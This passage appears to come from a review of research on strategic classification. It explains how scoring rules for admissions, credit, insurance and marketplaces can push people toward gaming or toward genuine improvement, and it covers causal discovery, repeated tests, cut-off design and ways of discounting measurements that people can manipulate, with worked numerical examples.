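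All of this assumes that the designer knows the causal effect of every action on every feature. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation, from teaching more to coaching and cheating. A school would need to know the effect of each. The designer would also need to anticipate actions that nobody intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's concern that parents might avoid food stamps if a child welfare risk score counts a family's use of public services.

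The model also has only one agent, or many identical ones. If cheating adds 3 points an hour for some students and 5 for others, equal weights will get only the less skilled cheaters to study. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) describes an extension by Alon and colleagues in which each action works better for some agents than for others. A nonlinear score can then do better than any linear one.

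### Making useful effort cheaper

A teacher who can't find weights that work may still be able to lower the cost of studying. *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies such discounts, for example cheaper tutoring for school applicants. The discount has to be large enough that improvement raises the score as much per unit of cost as the best form of gaming does.

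Suppose each hour of any activity costs the student 1, and cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. With equal weights, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 2.5. For studying to add as much per unit of cost as cheating, its cost must fall to 2/2.5, or 0.8, a discount of 0.2 an hour. The weights still matter. If the test counted for two thirds of the grade, an hour of cheating would add 3.33 and the discount would have to be 0.4.

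The discount also has to go to the right activity. If a school can't see who studies, it can't pay for hours of study, because students who cheat would claim the money too. It can pay for tutoring instead, but this works only if students who would rather cheat have no use for a tutor.

A designer who cares only about accurate decisions will subsidize some people and not others. Jin and colleagues find that if each extra point of skill raises the chance of being qualified by more than the last, the designer prefers to help people just below the cut-off, because their improvement costs less and is worth more per point. For a score on a continuous scale, the designer may not even want to eliminate gaming. As gaming declines, reducing it further adds less accuracy, while the cost of the subsidy stays the same. Finding the best discount is NP-hard in general, though Jin and colleagues give fast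 methods for some special cases.

Subsidies can increase inequality. If two groups start with the same skills but improvement costs one of them more, a self-interested designer will choose a discount that widens the gap between the groups' gains. Jin and colleagues suggest that a third party with broader aims, such as a government, could run the scheme and charge the decision-maker for the better accuracy. They show that the third party can break even whenever the decision-maker would have profited from running its own subsidy.

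### Pass or fail

So far every extra point has raised the score, but many decisions are yes or no. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, show how much difference this makes. In their model, people start with different features but need the same effort to change them, and the designer wants to maximize the population's average quality.

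If the score is a weighted sum, the designer can find the best weights by projecting quality onto the features they can see. This gives the score whose direction is closest to that of quality, among scores that use only those features. Suppose an insurer wants customers to drive safely and can see how fast they drive and how hard they brake, but not how tired they are. If all these habits are equally hard to change, the insurer should weight speed and braking by their effects on safety. It doesn't need to know how its customers drive now, because every customer gains the same amount from each point.

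Only people close enough to a cut-off to reach it will respond to it. A cut-off on a score that tracks quality less well may therefore do more good than one on the score that tracks it best, if more people are just below it. To choose between them, the designer needs to know how people's features are distributed. Haghtalab and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves at least a quarter of the greatest possible gain, assuming some noise in the measurements and a tool for finding dense regions in the data.

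Ahmadi and colleagues look instead for rules that accept as many qualified people as possible. Raising the cut-off to prevent gaming, as in the marketplace's move from 90% to 95%, can discourage people who would otherwise have improved.

They have a better method for a designer who can choose from a fixed list of criteria. Suppose a school will give a diploma to anyone who meets any one of its criteria, and students choose whichever is easiest for them. The table gives each student's cost and whether they would really learn anything:

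| | Certificate | Exam | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 1, by gaming | 2, by learning | 3, by learning |
| Student B | 1, by learning | 2, by gaming | 3, by learning |

The algorithm starts with every criterion and removes any that somebody meets by gaming. Both students first choose the certificate, which A games, so the school drops it. Both then choose the exam, which B games, so the school drops that too. Only the portfolio is left, and both students learn. B had been learning until the school dropped the certificate. Removing one gameable criterion can therefore lead to gaming on another, so the school has to check again after each removal.

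At least as many qualified students earn a diploma under the final list as under any list that nobody games. The school drops a criterion only when some student prefers gaming it to everything else still on the list. That student would still game it if other criteria were removed, so no list free of gaming can include it. The final list therefore keeps every criterion that could belong on such a list.

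The school can also use this method without knowing anyone's costs, if it can test afterwards whether graduates are qualified. With 20 possible criteria, about 2,400 students are enough to be 95% sure that at most 5% of students will get an undeserved diploma. But if the school accepts a few undeserved diplomas in exchange for more deserved ones, finding the best list becomes NP-hard. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) follows this theory with an empirical study of agents who both improve and game.

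### When gaming may not work

In these models, people know exactly what their effort will achieve. But in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, cheating and studying each raise a score by a random amount, which changes who cheats.

Suppose passing an exam is worth 1 to a student. Cheating costs 0.2 and adds between 0 and 10 points, with every amount equally likely. Studying costs 0.5 and adds between 5 and 15 points, again with every amount equally likely. A student 2 points short of the cut-off passes 80% of the time by cheating, for an expected gain of 0.6 after costs. Studying would guarantee a pass but gain only 0.5. A student 7 points short passes 30% of the time by cheating and 80% of the time by studying, for expected gains of 0.1 and 0.3, so studying is better. Students less than 3 points short of the cut-off cheat, those between 3 and 10 points short study, and those further away do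 nothing.

If studying cost 0.75, nobody would study. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also find an intermediate pattern, in which students just below the cut-off cheat, those somewhat further away study, and those even further away cheat in the hope of a lucky result. In all three patterns, the students closest to the cut-off choose cheating, which might fail, because it costs less than studying, which is certain to work.

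A higher cut-off can therefore produce more improvement. If the pass mark rises from 70 to 75, a student at 68 who would have cheated is now 7 points short and studies instead, but a student at 62 who would have studied is 13 points short and gives up. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that a firm that anticipates these responses sets a higher cut-off than one that doesn't, and gets more improvement and less gaming by unqualified people. The proof assumes, among other things, that unqualified people's scores lie closer together than the width of the range in which improvement pays. In this example that range is 7 points wide, so the firm could get every unqualified student to study only if their scores were all within 7 points of each other.

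The higher cut-off means that more qualified people have to game to get in. If the firm follows a fairness rule by lowering the cut-off for a disadvantaged group to equalize acceptance rates, that group may have less reason to improve. In simulations based on American credit scores, a firm that anticipated people's responses could satisfy the rule without losing this improvement.

### Repeated tests

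With one test and one feature, people take the easiest route to the cut-off, which is usually gaming. But students take many tests, and what they learn for one still helps with the next. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work by Harris and colleagues on a version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model with many rounds. In this version, only improvement carries over between rounds, so a designer can encourage useful behavior that no score could encourage in a single round.

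Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, calculate how far the cost of improvement can exceed the cost of gaming before people always prefer gaming. Let c⁺ be the cost of raising a score by one point through improvement, and c⁻ the cost of doing so through gaming. People keep a fraction γ of their skill from one period to the next, and they value a payoff in the next period at β times the same payoff now.

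Suppose there is a test every month, β is 0.9 and γ is 0.8. Cheating takes 1 unit of effort per point and has to be repeated each month, while studying takes 3 units per point. A student who cheats to stay one point higher forever puts in 1 unit every month, for a discounted total of 10. A student who studies instead puts in 3 units in the first month and then 0.6 a month to make up for forgetting, for a discounted total of 8.4. Studying therefore takes less effort in the long run. If it took 4 units per point, the total would be 11.2 and the student would cheat.

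In general, staying one point higher costs c⁺(1 − βγ)/(1 − β) by improving and c⁻/(1 − β) by gaming. Huang and colleagues prove that no sequence of cut-offs will get an agent to improve if

(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻

If β is 0.9 and γ is 0.8, then 1 − βγ is 0.28, so a designer can encourage improvement only if it costs at most about 3.6 times as much as gaming. If people kept only half their skill each period (γ = 0.5), the limit would be about 1.8 times.

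### Promotion and relegation

Improvement requires both staying under this limit and setting the right cut-offs. Huang and colleagues study a ladder of levels, each with a higher reward and a harder test than the last. A good result moves the agent up a level, a poor one moves it down, and anything in between leaves it where it is. Higher levels can also raise the agent's skill directly, as when a good grade gets a student into a class with better teaching. Huang and colleagues call this the leg-up effect, and it adds δ to the agent's skill each period for every level above the first.

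With only two levels, a cut-off that is too low encourages gaming, because an agent can cheat to reach the upper level and then rely on the leg-up. If the cut-off is too high, maintaining the required skill isn't worth the effort, so agents either cheat or give up. For some cut-offs in between, agents close to the cut-off improve, those further away cheat, and the furthest do nothing. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found instead that the closest agents cheat, but their agents face a single decision and have no future tests to keep their skills up for.

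The solution that Huang and colleagues propose is to set each level's cut-off at the skill that the level itself can sustain. At level l this is

δ(l − 1)/(1 − γ)

If δ is 1 and γ is 0.8, the cut-offs for the second, third and fourth levels are 5, 10 and 15. An agent at the third level with a skill of 10 forgets 2 points each period and gains 2 from the leg-up, so it stays at 10 without further effort. A higher cut-off would force the agent to keep working to stay at its level, and a lower one would let it cheat its way up and then gain the skill from the leg-up.

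They prove that a ladder like this can take an agent to any level of skill through honest effort alone, provided the reward for each level is large enough and the cost of gaming is not too low relative to the cost of improvement. With β at 0.9 and γ at 0.8, the cost condition holds if improvement costs at most about 2.6 times as much as gaming. The theorem does not guarantee this result for ratios between 2.6 and 3.6.

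The unlimited climb also depends on each new level adding as much to the leg-up as the one before, which no real school could keep up forever. Without any leg-up, skill has a limit, because people with more skill also have more to forget. The designer cannot sustain a skill of

r / ((1 − β)(1 − γ)²c⁺)

or more, where r is the extra reward for each level. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 quadruples this limit, while raising β from 0.8 to 0.9 only doubles it. A designer may therefore gain more by helping people to retain what they learn than by getting them to think further ahead.

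*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) compares an agent that never games with one that never improves, in a series of levels where promotion depends partly on chance. The agent that never improves eventually loses all its skill. If the steps between levels are small enough, the agent that never games has the higher long-run payoff, even though gaming costs less. In simulations, its advantage grew as the designer divided the same final standard into more levels. However, improvement cost only 7% more than gaming in those simulations, and the proofs cover only agents who look one step ahead.

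They also found that a little honesty can make the designer worse off. Agents that improved less than about a tenth of the time reached more levels than agents that only cheated, and then cheated at those levels too, which made the tests less accurate.

### Misjudging the agents

To choose the cut-offs, the designer needs to know how quickly people forget, how far ahead they look, and what improvement and gaming cost them. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang and colleagues tested what happens when the designer gets these values wrong. They simulated people whose starting skills followed the distribution of American credit scores. They set both β and γ to 0.8, which made the limit on the cost of improvement about 2.8 times the cost of gaming.

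When improvement cost 0.8 and gaming cost 0.7, the best design had six levels, and people climbed them by improving. When improvement cost 1.5 and gaming cost 0.4, a ratio of 3.75, no design could make people improve. They gamed their way to the fifth of eight levels and stayed there, and the designer's payoff was about a sixth of its value in the first case.

The researchers then returned to the first case and gave the designer one wrong number at a time. The table gives the share of its payoff that the designer lost, with the share of gaming at the end of the simulation in brackets:

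| What the designer misjudged | Guess 10% too low | Guess 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| How much skill people retain | 0.4% (no gaming) | 82.4% (all gaming) |
| How much people value the future | 0.0% (no gaming) | 32.8% (28% gaming) |
| Cost of improvement | 1.3% (no gaming) | 0.0% (no gaming) |
| Cost of gaming | 0.0% (no gaming) | 2.6% (no gaming) |

Underestimating the cost of improvement by 30% also led to almost universal gaming. A designer who expects too much of people sets cut-offs that aren't worth reaching by honest effort, so they cheat. Expecting too little did almost no harm in these simulations. A designer who is unsure should therefore assume that people forget quickly, care little about the future and face a high cost of improvement.

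## Finding which measured features cause the goal

To choose weights or cut-offs that reward useful effort, designers need to know which actions advance the goal, but they often know only which features people who did well in the past tended to have. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a university in whose records both high school grades and the make of car a student's parents drive to the visit day predict the student's success. Applicants study if the university gives weight to grades, but if it gives weight to cars, they rent expensive ones, and the car stops predicting success. The university can't tell from its records alone which feature will still predict success once applicants know that it counts.

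### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which determines its value from other variables and a noise term for everything left out. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value, which can change variables downstream in the graph but not those upstream.

Miller and colleagues use the example of a software company that screens job applicants by the code they have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people more skilled, an applicant who contributes more to get the job becomes a better engineer. If instead skill leads people to contribute more, the extra contributions don't improve the applicant's skill. Both causal models can produce the same correlation between contributions and skill.

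They define the improvement that a classifier f incentivizes as

I(f) = (average true label after agents respond to f) − (average true label before)

The classifier incentivizes improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. The label after the response is the label the same people would have if they had their new features and all their other circumstances stayed the same.

Because this is an average, a rule can incentivize improvement even if many agents game it. On the marketplace, the seller at 86% would deliver eight more parcels on time by hiring couriers and ten fewer by refusing village orders. If 60 of 100 such sellers hire couriers and the other 40 refuse village orders, buyers get 80 more on-time parcels a month, so the badge incentivizes improvement. If the sellers split evenly, buyers get 100 fewer, so the badge incentivizes gaming.

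### Non-causal features can reward improvement

A designer might decide to drop every feature that doesn't cause the goal. Miller and colleagues give an example where this would be a mistake. It has three variables:

X = U₁

Y = X + U₂

Z = Y + U₃

The noise terms U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Y is the true label, X causes it, and Z is only a consequence of it. In the hiring example, X could be training, Y skill and Z contributions. Suppose the company scores applicants on Z alone, and that changing X by a and Z by b costs an applicant

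½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²)

The applicant chooses a and b to maximize b minus this cost. If C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1, the best choice is a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. Only the change in X affects skill, so skill changes by −C₁₂.

Let C₁₁ and C₂₂ both be 1.25. If C₁₂ is −0.75, training makes contributing easier. The applicant raises X by 0.75 and Z by 1.25, and skill rises by 0.75. Doing both costs 0.625, whereas raising Z by 1.25 without any training would cost 0.98. If C₁₂ is +0.75, training and contributing take time from each other. The applicant still raises Z by 1.25 but cuts X by 0.75, and skill falls by 0.75. The same score, which uses only a non-causal feature, raises skill in the first case and lowers it in the second, so checking whether a score leaves out non-causal features doesn't reliably show whether it creates good incentives.

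Rewarding a feature that causes the goal can also do harm. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives a car insurance example in which having a motorcycle license makes a driver one unit safer. But learning to ride also gives people a taste for thrills, which the insurer cannot see and which makes them two units less safe. A discount for license holders therefore makes customers less safe overall. Owning a car does not in itself make a driver safer, but people who buy a new one drive more carefully to protect it, which makes them two units safer. The insurer would do better to give the discount to car owners.

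### Why designing for improvement requires causal knowledge

Suppose a procedure took data on features and labels, and the costs of changing each feature, and always either found a classifier that incentivizes improvement or correctly reported that none exists. Miller and colleagues prove that this procedure could also solve a well-known hard problem in causal discovery, finding the direction of every arrow in a causal graph given only which variables the arrows connect.

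The proof finds the direction of the arrow between contributions and skill by treating skill as the label and giving the procedure an invented cost function. Under this function, changing contributions has no cost, and changing anything else costs more than any score is worth. If contributions cause skill, some classifier can raise skill by rewarding the right number of contributions, so the procedure returns one. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions cannot affect skill, so the procedure reports failure. Running the procedure once for each arrow gives the whole graph. The right number of contributions may depend on where a person started, so the proof also gives the classifier a copy of each person's original number, which is too costly to change.

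The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The graph has no loops, and no hidden factor influences two of the variables at once.
- Feature values are bounded, and agents come at least roughly close to their best response.
- For every arrow, some intervention on the cause raises the average value of the effect.

The last assumption holds, under standard technical conditions, when each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails if, for example, Y is X multiplied by an independent random number that averages zero. Changing X then changes how widely Y varies but not Y's average.

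Observational data generally cannot settle the direction of causation, so no procedure that uses only such data can always find a rule that encourages improvement. Miller and colleagues say that their theorems are "not hardness results per se", because the designer's obstacle is missing information, which experiments or prior knowledge can supply. A designer might also find a good rule for a particular problem by luck.

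Some models include this knowledge without mentioning causes. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the designer already knows which kinds of effort are useful. Other researchers assume a cost function that increases with how much an action raises the true label and is zero if the action doesn't raise it. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a function is also as hard as finding the direction of the arrows in the causal graph.

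### Learning causes from people's responses

A designer who can change the rule and watch what happens doesn't have to rely on old records, because each new rule is an experiment.

The simplest approach is to keep retraining. In Bechavod and colleagues' model, each person changes whichever feature raises their score most for the effort, and the designer regularly refits a linear regression to the changed features and the outcomes that followed. When families rent expensive cars, cars become less correlated with success, so the university gives them less weight. It keeps the weight on grades because applicants who study to raise them also do better later.

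Retraining reveals the effects only of features that people change. Suppose a unit of one feature adds 1 to the outcome and a unit of another adds 2. Everybody starts at zero on both and can raise only one of them, by one unit. If the initial score favors the weaker feature, everybody raises that one. The regression correctly estimates its effect as 1, but has no data on the other feature. A common convention is to choose the smallest weights that fit the data, which gives the untested feature a weight of zero. Nobody then has a reason to raise it, so the designer never discovers that its effect is twice as large. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by putting a large weight on directions the data have not covered, so that somebody tries them.

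The changes also have to be genuine. Bechavod and colleagues exclude cheating from their model because falsifying a feature, whichever one it is, never affects the outcome. A marketplace that tried to learn from forged delivery logs might conclude that buyers don't care about punctuality, so it would need to get accurate logs first.

Shavit and colleagues show that a designer can find the rule with the best outcomes without identifying the causes. In their example, a car insurer can see whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle license. Minivan drivers tend to be careful, but only because many are worried parents, so buying a minivan doesn't make anyone safer. The insurer first records average safety with no discounts, then offers each of three new groups a discount for a different feature. Average safety rises by 2 with the discount for owning a car, doesn't change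 with the minivan discount and falls by 1 with the license discount.

The best weights are proportional to these changes. The insurer should therefore reward car owners and charge license holders more, even though a license in itself makes a driver safer. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, this rule raises safety by 2.24, compared with 2 for rewarding car ownership alone. The method requires testing one more rule than there are visible features, and the insurer can test all the rules at once on separate groups. The insurer doesn't need to know what customers do to earn a discount or which features it fails to measure, but the method assumes that effects are linear and that the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort.

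Shavit and colleagues' method can show the insurer how much each feature itself affects safety only if the insurer can see every feature that matters. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) allows for hidden factors that people cannot change. In its example, a student's background affects both SAT scores and college grades, so an ordinary regression attributes some of the effect of background to the SAT.

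They use the scoring rule as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts a feature but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose a university randomly tells half its applicants that the SAT will count for more. If that half scores 50 points higher on average and later gets college grades 0.02 higher, each SAT point adds 0.0004. Background cannot explain the difference, because random assignment gives both halves a similar mix of backgrounds. With several features, the university runs one regression of the features on the weights and another of the outcomes on the weights, then combines the two. The method requires three things:

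- The rule affects the features.
- The rule affects the outcome only through the measured features.
- The rule is independent of people's hidden characteristics, which the university can ensure by setting the weights at random.

Harris and colleagues compared ordinary regression with an instrumental variable method on simulated applicants based on the records of 1,000 real students. In the simulation, background affected both test scores and college grades, but the SAT had no effect on college grades. Ordinary regression estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised a student's college grade average by about 0.05, and this error remained with more data. The instrumental variable estimate approached the true value of zero over 5,000 applicants.

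Varying the weights means treating similar applicants differently. The university can vary them less, but halving the variance doubles the bound on the error, and the university would need four times as many applicants to restore the original bound.

The method would fail for the insurer that Shavit and colleagues describe. A discount affects accidents by changing how carefully people drive, which the insurer doesn't measure.

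| Method | What the designer must observe | What it finds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (Bechavod and colleagues) | Changed features and later outcomes | Effects of the features people have changed | People fake the features |
| One rule per feature (Shavit and colleagues) | Average outcome under each rule | The rule with the best average outcome | Effects are not linear |
| Regression under a well-chosen rule (Shavit and colleagues) | Every feature that affects the outcome, and the outcome | The effect of each feature | A cause is hidden |
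| Rules as instruments (Harris and colleagues) | The rule each person faced, their features and their outcome | The effect of each feature, despite hidden background | People change hidden causes in response to the rule |

All these methods require waiting for outcomes. A lender may learn within months whether a borrower is missing payments, while a university waits years for its students' final grades. Shavit and colleagues recommend their methods mainly where the delay is short, and warn that decisions are less accurate while the experiments run. Harris and colleagues assume that people know the full rule and respond to it rationally, and a designer would have to check that assumption before trusting the estimates.

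### Features that change for more than one reason

Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, object that sorting measured features into causal and non-causal ones is sometimes meaningless. People can usually change a measured feature only indirectly, by changing something unmeasured that may or may not affect the goal. A student can raise an exam score by working hard or by hiring an impostor to sit the exam. The marketplace's on-time rate has the same problem, because a seller can raise it by hiring couriers or by no longer delivering to the villages.

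The objection is a good reason to do more than label features. It is weaker against Miller and colleagues' definition, which depends on what happens to the true label rather than on which feature moved. Shavit and colleagues' method for finding the best rule, published four years earlier, also partly avoids the problem because it measures the average outcome under each rule, however people responded.

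But what the designer learns this way may not last. If couriers raise their prices, more sellers will refuse village orders instead, and a badge that used to encourage improvement will start to encourage gaming. An instrumental variable estimate has the same weakness. If half of the extra SAT points came from cheating, the estimate would show half the true benefit of a point gained by studying, and it would be wrong again as soon as cheating became easier.

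Xie and colleagues propose a model in which unqualified people either manipulate or try to improve, in both cases by imitating qualified people. Manipulators get features like those of qualified people but risk detection, while those who try to improve may fail. The designer doesn't need to determine which features are causal, but still needs controlled experiments to estimate the chances of detection and of successful improvement.

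In a simulation using American credit scores, a lender gave the benefits of successful improvement 1.5 times their normal weight when choosing its cut-offs. The share of unqualified applicants who manipulated fell from 21% to 14% among white applicants and from 28% to 16% among Black applicants. The lender's payoff fell by less than 1% for white applicants and about 7% for Black applicants.

### Accuracy when outcomes can change

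Some designers only want accurate decisions. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) point out that a change in the true label can make a classifier less accurate, whether the change is good or bad. They distinguish causal features from correlative ones, which predict the label only because they correlate with some hidden cause.

If a classifier uses only correlative features, people's responses to it change the relationship between features and labels. If it uses only causal features, and these are independent of the hidden causes, people's responses change the distribution of the features but not their relationship to the labels. This makes causal features more dependable, but leaving out the correlative ones loses information about the hidden causes.

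Horowitz and Rosenfeld's own method uses both kinds of feature and estimates how labels will change as people respond. They tested it on data about card fraud and spam, with simulated responses:

| Accuracy | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring people's responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Anticipating responses but assuming labels stay fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Anticipating changes in both features and labels | 87.8% | 92.7% |

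In the spam test, one causal feature helped up to a point and did harm beyond it. The method that assumed fixed labels gave people an incentive to go past that point, which turned 7% of them from positive cases into negative ones. Its 91% accuracy was calculated under the same assumption, so it didn't count these changes.

Retraining on causal features alone improved accuracy much less than the full method did. Horowitz and Rosenfeld also tested their method after mislabeling which features were causal. Accuracy fell slowly as they mislabeled more features, but quickly when they dropped the same features. A designer who is unsure about a feature may therefore lose less accuracy by keeping it and guessing whether it is causal.

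*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a classifier that uses only causal features makes no errors. Suppose a borrower repays if their income, in thousands of dollars, plus some hidden amount between −10 and +10 comes to at least 50. Everyone with an income of 60 or more repays, nobody below 40 does, and those in between may or may not. If a loan is worth enough for applicants to raise their income by 20, the bank can set its cut-off at 60. Everyone who started at 40 or above then reaches 60 and repays, and everyone the bank rejects would have defaulted. The rule still makes no errors if applicants become willing to make larger changes. If the bank also rewarded education, and education predicted repayment only because it reflects family background, some applicants could qualify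 by getting a diploma instead of raising their income, and then default.

This requires that the hidden amount matter only within a limited range and that applicants be able to move outside it. Otherwise, the bank has to weigh the information it loses by dropping the other features against the errors it makes when applicants change them. Góis and colleagues also find that borrowers can be better off with a bank that anticipates their responses, because those who game their way into a loan may be worse off later.

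Shrivastava and colleagues don't require the designer to sort features. They assume that people who move to new features are as likely to be qualified as those who started there, and that raising a feature never lowers the chance of being qualified, so a response can never make anyone less qualified. This saves the designer a great deal of work, but it assumes that changing a feature changes qualification, which the other methods investigate. Under this assumption, the university that saw better results from students with expensive family cars would expect renting such a car to improve a student's results. In Miller and colleagues' example with a C₁₂ of +0.75, the original relationship between the features and skill implies that skill will rise by 0.25, but it falls by 0.75.

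### Who decides what counts as gaming

Whoever runs the system usually chooses the true label, and calling a response "gaming" tends to condemn it. Miller and colleagues cite Malte Ziewitz's study of how people come to see search engine optimization, the work of getting web pages to rank higher, as ethical or unethical. They also cite Jenna Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can be a way for people to exercise control over a rule that affects them, and can be legitimate whether or not it improves the label.

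Suppose the software company's filter rejects a skilled engineer because of an awkwardly worded resume. The engineer rewrites it and gets the job. The causal definition doesn't count this as improvement because the engineer's skill hasn't changed. But the rewrite corrected the company's mistake, and both sides gained.

A rule can also improve the average label and still be unfair to individuals. Harris and colleagues argue that two people should get similar scores if they are alike in the features that cause the outcome and in their ability to improve those features. Scoring people by the true causal weights meets this standard. Under other weights, the gap between two such people's scores can be arbitrarily large, because one may be much better at changing features that don't affect the outcome. A company that scored applicants on open-source contributions might raise average skill, as in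 the Gaussian example, while rejecting equally skilled people who have no free time to contribute.

The people being scored may also be worse off under a rule that improves their labels. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's card fraud test, their method improved the labels of about 12% of users, while the classifier that ignored people's responses improved 0.3%. But 60% of users changed their features, up from 20%, and their average payoff after costs fell from 0.25 to −0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1.

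## Discounting measurements that agents can move

A designer who can't turn gaming into useful effort can still base decisions less on what people can game. The simplest way is to require a higher score, which protects accuracy but holds honest people to a stricter standard because others game.

### Raising the cut-off

Suppose a college wants to admit everyone whose true score is at least 70. Admission is worth 1 to each applicant, and coaching costs 1 for each point it adds to a score and teaches nothing. With a cut-off of 70, everyone whose true score is at least 69 can get in. The college can keep out unqualified applicants by raising the cut-off to 71, as with the marketplace's move from 90% to 95%.

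An applicant with a true score of 70.4 who used to get in without coaching now has to spend 0.6 on it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) uses the term social burden for the average cost that qualified people must pay to be accepted. It proves that, among a broad class of assumptions about behavior, planning for perfectly informed and rational agents leads to the highest social burden. The main restriction on the class is that nobody spends more on changing their features than acceptance is worth.

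The burden also falls unevenly. If coaching costs some applicants 2 per point, they can afford only half a point. A cut-off of 71 then rejects qualified applicants in this group whose true scores are between 70 and 70.5. A cut-off of 70.5 would sort this group correctly but admit unqualified applicants from the group with cheaper coaching, so no single cut-off is right for both. Two 2019 papers, one by Milli and colleagues and one by Hu and colleagues, studied such social costs. According to Jagadeesan and colleagues, most of this work also assumes that people know the rule and respond perfectly.

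In practice, people don't seem to respond perfectly to a rule. If borrowers did, their credit scores would pile up at lenders' cut-offs, with nobody just below. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that American credit scores in 2003 were smoothly distributed, even though 620 was a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. In their model, each agent responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The best cut-off is then lower than it would be if agents responded perfectly, and qualified people have to do less to be accepted.

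The college might look for the right cut-off by refitting it every year to the latest applicants. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no cut-off is stable under refitting if even a small share of people never game. With a cut-off of 71, the college would find that it was rejecting qualified, honest applicants who scored 70.5, so it would lower the cut-off to 70. Unqualified applicants would then get coached to exactly 70. The college would raise the cut-off slightly to exclude them, and they would get coached to the new cut-off.

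### Using less of the data than it seems to deserve

Many decisions are a matter of degree, such as a credit limit or a website's search ranking. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how strongly these decisions should depend on data that people can change. The designer publishes a linear rule

Y = βx + β₀

where x is the measurement and Y is the decision. Each agent has a natural level η, which is what the designer wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The agent responds to the rule with

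x = η + mβγ

where m measures how easy the data is to manipulate. The designer wants to minimize the average squared gap between Y and η.

A larger weight β makes everyone game more. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the extra gaming wouldn't reduce accuracy, because the designer could subtract the same amount from every measurement. But abilities differ, so a search engine can't tell whether a site looks relevant because it is relevant or because its owner is good at gaming the rankings.

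In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated with variance 1. With the best choice of β₀, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. It has two parts, the information that gaming destroys and the error from not making the best use of what is left:

| Weight β | How the designer gets it | Lost information | Poor use of the data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
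| 1 | Fits it to data from before anyone gamed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Refits it until it stops changing | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Anticipates the response | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0 | Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weight from clean data does no better here than ignoring the data. Refitting removes most of the error, but the designer should set the weight below the refitted value of 0.68. That value already makes the best use of the data, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm to accuracy and immediately reduces gaming.

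The designer has to commit to the lower weight. Once agents have responded to 0.59, the data they produce would support a weight of 0.74, but a designer who switched to that weight would soon face more gaming. Competition makes commitment harder, because a bank that underuses credit data does worse than its rivals. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might intervene to get the better result.

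The result depends on what the designer wants to know. A college that cares enough about the ability to prepare for a test should give scores more weight, not less. The comparison with clean data can also change. If sellers of bad products are the most eager to buy fake reviews, gaming narrows the visible gap between good and bad products. The best weight may then be above 1, though still lower than any positive weight at which refitting would settle.

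### How credit-score coefficients shift

In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennesy study a lender who predicts repayment from a borrower's financial ratio. The lender estimates an intercept and a slope from past borrowers who had no reason to manipulate the ratio, then publishes the formula.

Suppose the chance of repayment used to be 50% plus 5 percentage points for each unit of the ratio, so borrowers with a ratio of 6 repaid 80% of the time. New borrowers can pay to inflate their ratio by 2. If half of those who now show a ratio of 6 really have a ratio of 4, that group repays only 75% of the time. Gamba and Hennesy prove that when the lender re-estimates the formula on the new borrowers, the intercept, the slope or both will be lower, unless the original slope was zero.

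They also find a case where the lender should make the slope steeper. If borrowers can only inflate the ratio by a fixed amount or leave it alone, and the ratio is a strong enough predictor, the lender's best formula gives every borrower a reason to inflate it. When every ratio is 2 too high, the lender can lower the intercept by 10 percentage points and predict as well as before, but every borrower bears the cost of inflating the ratio. When borrowers can choose how much to inflate and the cost rises with the square of the amount, the best formula is close to the one that re-estimation would leave unchanged.

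### Moving weight to what is hard to change

When a score combines several measurements, the designer can shift weight from those that are easy to change to those that aren't. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, turn this into a method that works with real data. In the simplest version, an agent with gaming ability γ responds to a weight βₖ by raising measurement k by

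γβₖ / cₖ

where cₖ is how costly that measurement is to change. The designer chooses the weights that predict best after this response.

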